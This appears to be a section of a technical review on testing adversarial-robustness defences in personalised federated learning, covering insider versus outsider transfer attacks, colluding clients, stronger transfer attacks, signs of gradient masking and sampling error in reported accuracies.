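Kim and colleagues' tests of adversarial training show that the wrong surrogate can make a defence look much stronger than it is. FAT is FedAvg with adversarial training, and the outsider again attacks using a separately trained FedAvg model. The figures are average accuracies in per cent.

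| Data and defence | Clean | Under insider attack | Under outsider attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, FAT | 80 | 30 | 77 |
| CIFAR-10, pFedDef | 66 | 48 | 62 |
| CelebA, FAT | 78 | 18 | 69 |
| CelebA, pFedDef | 78 | 35 | 61 |
| Fake news, FAT | 61 | 0 | 61 |
| Fake news, pFedDef | 79 | 52 | 53 |

A tester who used only outside surrogates would rank FAT above pFedDef on CIFAR-10 and CelebA, although pFedDef is clearly better against fellow clients. On the news articles, the outsider's attack does not lower FAT's accuracy, while the insider's attack reduces it to zero. Kim and colleagues don't mention adversarial training for the outside model, so some of this gap may come from how that model was trained as well as from the outsider's lack of access.

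The same tests show why gradient alignment can't replace running the attack. On CIFAR-10, adding adversarial training to FedEM raised accuracy under insider attack from 13% to 48%. The alignment measure, on which higher values mean less agreement, rose only from 0.78 to 0.85, with a standard deviation of about 0.5 between clients.

### Colluding clients and saved models

Several malicious clients can combine their models as surrogates. In Kim and colleagues' tests, colluding clients averaged their perturbations, which made the attack more effective against undefended FedEM but not against pFedDef.

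This is a fairly mild form of collusion. If three perturbations of length ε are at right angles to one another, their average has length 0.58ε, so the attack uses little more than half its budget unless the clients rescale it. Kim and colleagues don't mention rescaling. Colluding clients can avoid this shrinkage by computing each PGD step on the average of their models' losses. They can also craft an attack on two of their models and test it on the third to choose the step size and number of steps without contacting the victim.

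For one victim among 40 clients, there are 741 possible pairs of colluders and 9,139 groups of three. A tester can sample some groups at random and add a few whose data together cover the victim's classes.

The transfer table also needs a separate figure for attackers whose data resemble the victim's. Xiong and colleagues' bound on the distance between two clients' parameters depends on the difference between the clients' class shares, which is zero when the shares are equal. If each client holds two of ten classes chosen at random, only one pair of clients in 45 has the same two. A federation of 40 clients would have about 35 such cases among its 1,560 ordered pairs, too few to change the mean noticeably. But a malicious client targeting a particular victim could collect data to match the victim's.

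The tester should also craft attacks on models saved from several earlier rounds, both individually and as an ensemble, and use them against the final personalised models. Under FedRep, the tester should pair each saved representation with the head the client used in the same round, because a later head may not fit it. *pFedDef v1*, the published code for Kim and colleagues' experiments, includes client-to-client and ensemble attacks and could be a starting point for these tests.

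### How much depends on the attack

PGD is a standard attack for white-box tests, but its adversarial examples often transfer poorly. *On the Robustness of Distributed Machine Learning against Transfer Attacks* (Andreina, Zimmer and Karame, 2024) notes that plain white-box attacks have limited success on other models, while newer methods reach success rates very close to 100% on undefended models. A low success rate with PGD may therefore be weak evidence that the defence works.

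Newer methods look for changes that depend less on the surrogate's details. Some add momentum to the gradient or alter the network's internal features, while others resize, shift or mix the image before computing each gradient. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* explains the differences between them with a bound on the attacker's expected loss on unknown target models. (The attacker's loss is low when the attack succeeds.) The bound depends on three quantities:

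- how well the adversarial example works on the surrogates
- how sharply the attacker's loss rises around that example
- how far the surrogates differ, as a group, from the possible targets

The paper finds that earlier methods usually address only one or two of these. Flatness here is measured under small changes to the *input* near the finished example, while SAM optimises for flatness in the surrogate's *parameters*.

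Flatness around the adversarial example should help the attack transfer. Suppose that, along one direction, changes between 0.020 and 0.022 fool the surrogate, as do changes between 0.024 and 0.031. If both ranges lie 0.003 further out in the victim's model, a change of 0.021 from the narrow range fails, but a change of 0.028 from the wide one still works.

The paper's attack, DRAP, assembles surrogates with different weaknesses. For each surrogate, it finds a small *reverse* perturbation, which moves the current example in the direction that most weakens the attack, and then improves the attack from there. Examples that work only within a narrow region do badly under this procedure. The paper tests DRAP on CIFAR-10 and images from a 2017 competition, against both ordinary and adversarially trained targets, and reports significantly higher success rates than 23 other attacks.

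Those experiments did not involve clients of a federation, but a federation should suit such an attack. All clients share an architecture and many parameters, so surrogates and victims differ less than, for example, a ResNet and a vision transformer. Colluding clients can also pool their models to get a varied set of surrogates without training new ones.

Andreina and colleagues had several models vote, each with its own combination of architecture, optimiser and learning-rate schedule, and robust accuracy against a powerful transfer attack improved by up to about 40%. Heterogeneous training could therefore be a defence itself. But in a test of a different defence, the surrogate should use the victim's architecture and training settings, so that a mismatch between the models doesn't add to the measured robustness.

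It is best to run several attacks and count an image as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under all of them. If two attacks each leave 60% accuracy but succeed on different images, the model may classify as few as 20% of the images correctly under both. For Xiong and colleagues' results, the earlier comparison used the lowest of four average accuracies, which can be well above the accuracy when the attacker can choose the most effective attack for each image.

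### Three warning signs

A transferred attack that regularly does more damage than a white-box attack with the same budget is hard to explain unless the white-box attack is faulty. To first order, the white-box gain is an upper limit for any transferred attack, as Andreina and colleagues also derive. Individual images can exceed this limit at larger budgets, where the approximation is poor, but if this happens consistently over many images, it suggests that the victim's gradients are masked. The comparison has to include a true white-box attack. In Kim and colleagues' local adversarial training on the news articles, for example, the outsider did more damage than the insider (40% accuracy against 48%), but neither had the victim's model, so this result is not evidence of masking.

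Robust accuracy that stays high as the budget grows is equally suspicious. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an L∞ budget of 0.5 lets the attacker turn every image the same uniform grey. The classifier must then give every image the same label, so its accuracy can't exceed the share of the most common class. That limit is 10% for a client with ten equally common classes and 50% for a client with two. A tester should therefore calculate each client's limit before judging the curve. A working white-box attack should push accuracy well below the limit.

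An iterated attack can adjust its direction at each step, so it should do at least as much damage as a one-step attack on the model that produced the gradients. If FGSM does more damage than PGD there, the gradients are probably misleading or the PGD settings are bad. This check works only on the diagonal of the transfer table, where the surrogate and target are the same model. Between models, an iterated attack can overfit to the surrogate, so a single step may transfer better even without gradient masking.

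Both attacks must also be able to use the whole budget. Kim and colleagues used a step size of 0.01 per value, so each step moves a CIFAR-10 image by at most 0.55 in Euclidean distance, and reaching their budget of 4.5 takes at least nine steps. Their standard ten-step attack therefore has at most one step left to refine the perturbation after reaching the edge of the budget. They found that more steps do more damage, which may be partly because the attack can move the image further.

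### Sampling error and the worst-off clients

Robust accuracy measured on a sample of images has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/N)

where p is the accuracy and N the number of images. At 50% accuracy on 1,000 images, this is 1.6 percentage points, so the 95% interval is about ±3 points. The difference between two defences tested on separate samples of that size has an interval of about ±4.4 points. The smallest gain from Xiong and colleagues' filter, 1.1 points, would be well within this range if it came from two samples of 1,000 images.

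Testing both defences on the same images reduces the error in the estimated difference between them, because only images where one defence succeeds and the other fails affect that difference. If only defence A resists the attack on 60 of 1,000 images and only defence B does on 40, A's measured robustness is 2 percentage points higher, with a 95% confidence interval of about ±2 points.

These formulas cover only the choice of images, and retraining the federation from another random seed can change the result more. In accuracy tests across three seeds, *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics*, the study of backdoors, found that FedProx closed between about 6% and 30% of the gap between local and centralised training. The study reports its main comparison of attacks and defences over five seeds with confidence intervals, which is better than a single run.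 However, with only five pairs, the two-sided p-value of its paired Wilcoxon test can't fall below 0.0625, so a non-significant result is weak evidence that two methods perform equally well. The study also chose the best training round of each run on the test data, which tends to make results look too good. A robustness test should use separate images for choosing the model and for the final attack.

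Mean accuracy across clients can hide failures on individual clients. If 36 of 40 clients keep 52% accuracy under attack and four keep only 12%, the mean is 48%. Kim and colleagues report a mean of 48% for pFedDef on CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of 12 points across clients. On the news articles, the mean is 52% and the standard deviation is 32 points, so the mean describes few clients well.

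The lowest accuracy measured across clients tends to understate the true robustness of the weakest client. Suppose all 40 clients have a true robust accuracy of 50% and the tester uses 50 images for each. The standard error per client is 7 points, and the lowest result will typically be about 35% by chance alone. To reduce this bias, the tester can identify the worst few clients in one round of tests and measure them again on new images.

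### The published evidence for the three-part defence

The public listing of Fan and Chen's results gives accuracies of 79.32% on CIFAR-10, 49.02% on CIFAR-100 and 99.53% on GTSRB, but doesn't specify an attack or a perturbation budget. Neither the listing nor the abstract indicates whether they averaged gradients over noise draws, used gradient-free attacks, retrained the surrogate without the sensitivity term, or tested colluding clients and saved models. We therefore can't count the defence as having passed or failed any of these tests.

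Retraining the surrogate is probably the most informative test to run first for an operator who implements a version of the defence. Suppose that when attackers use their personalised models unchanged, accuracy under attack is 45% with the full defence and 32% without the sensitivity term. If retraining the surrogate with β = 0 lowers the 45% to 33%, nearly all of the term's benefit depended on attackers leaving their models unchanged.
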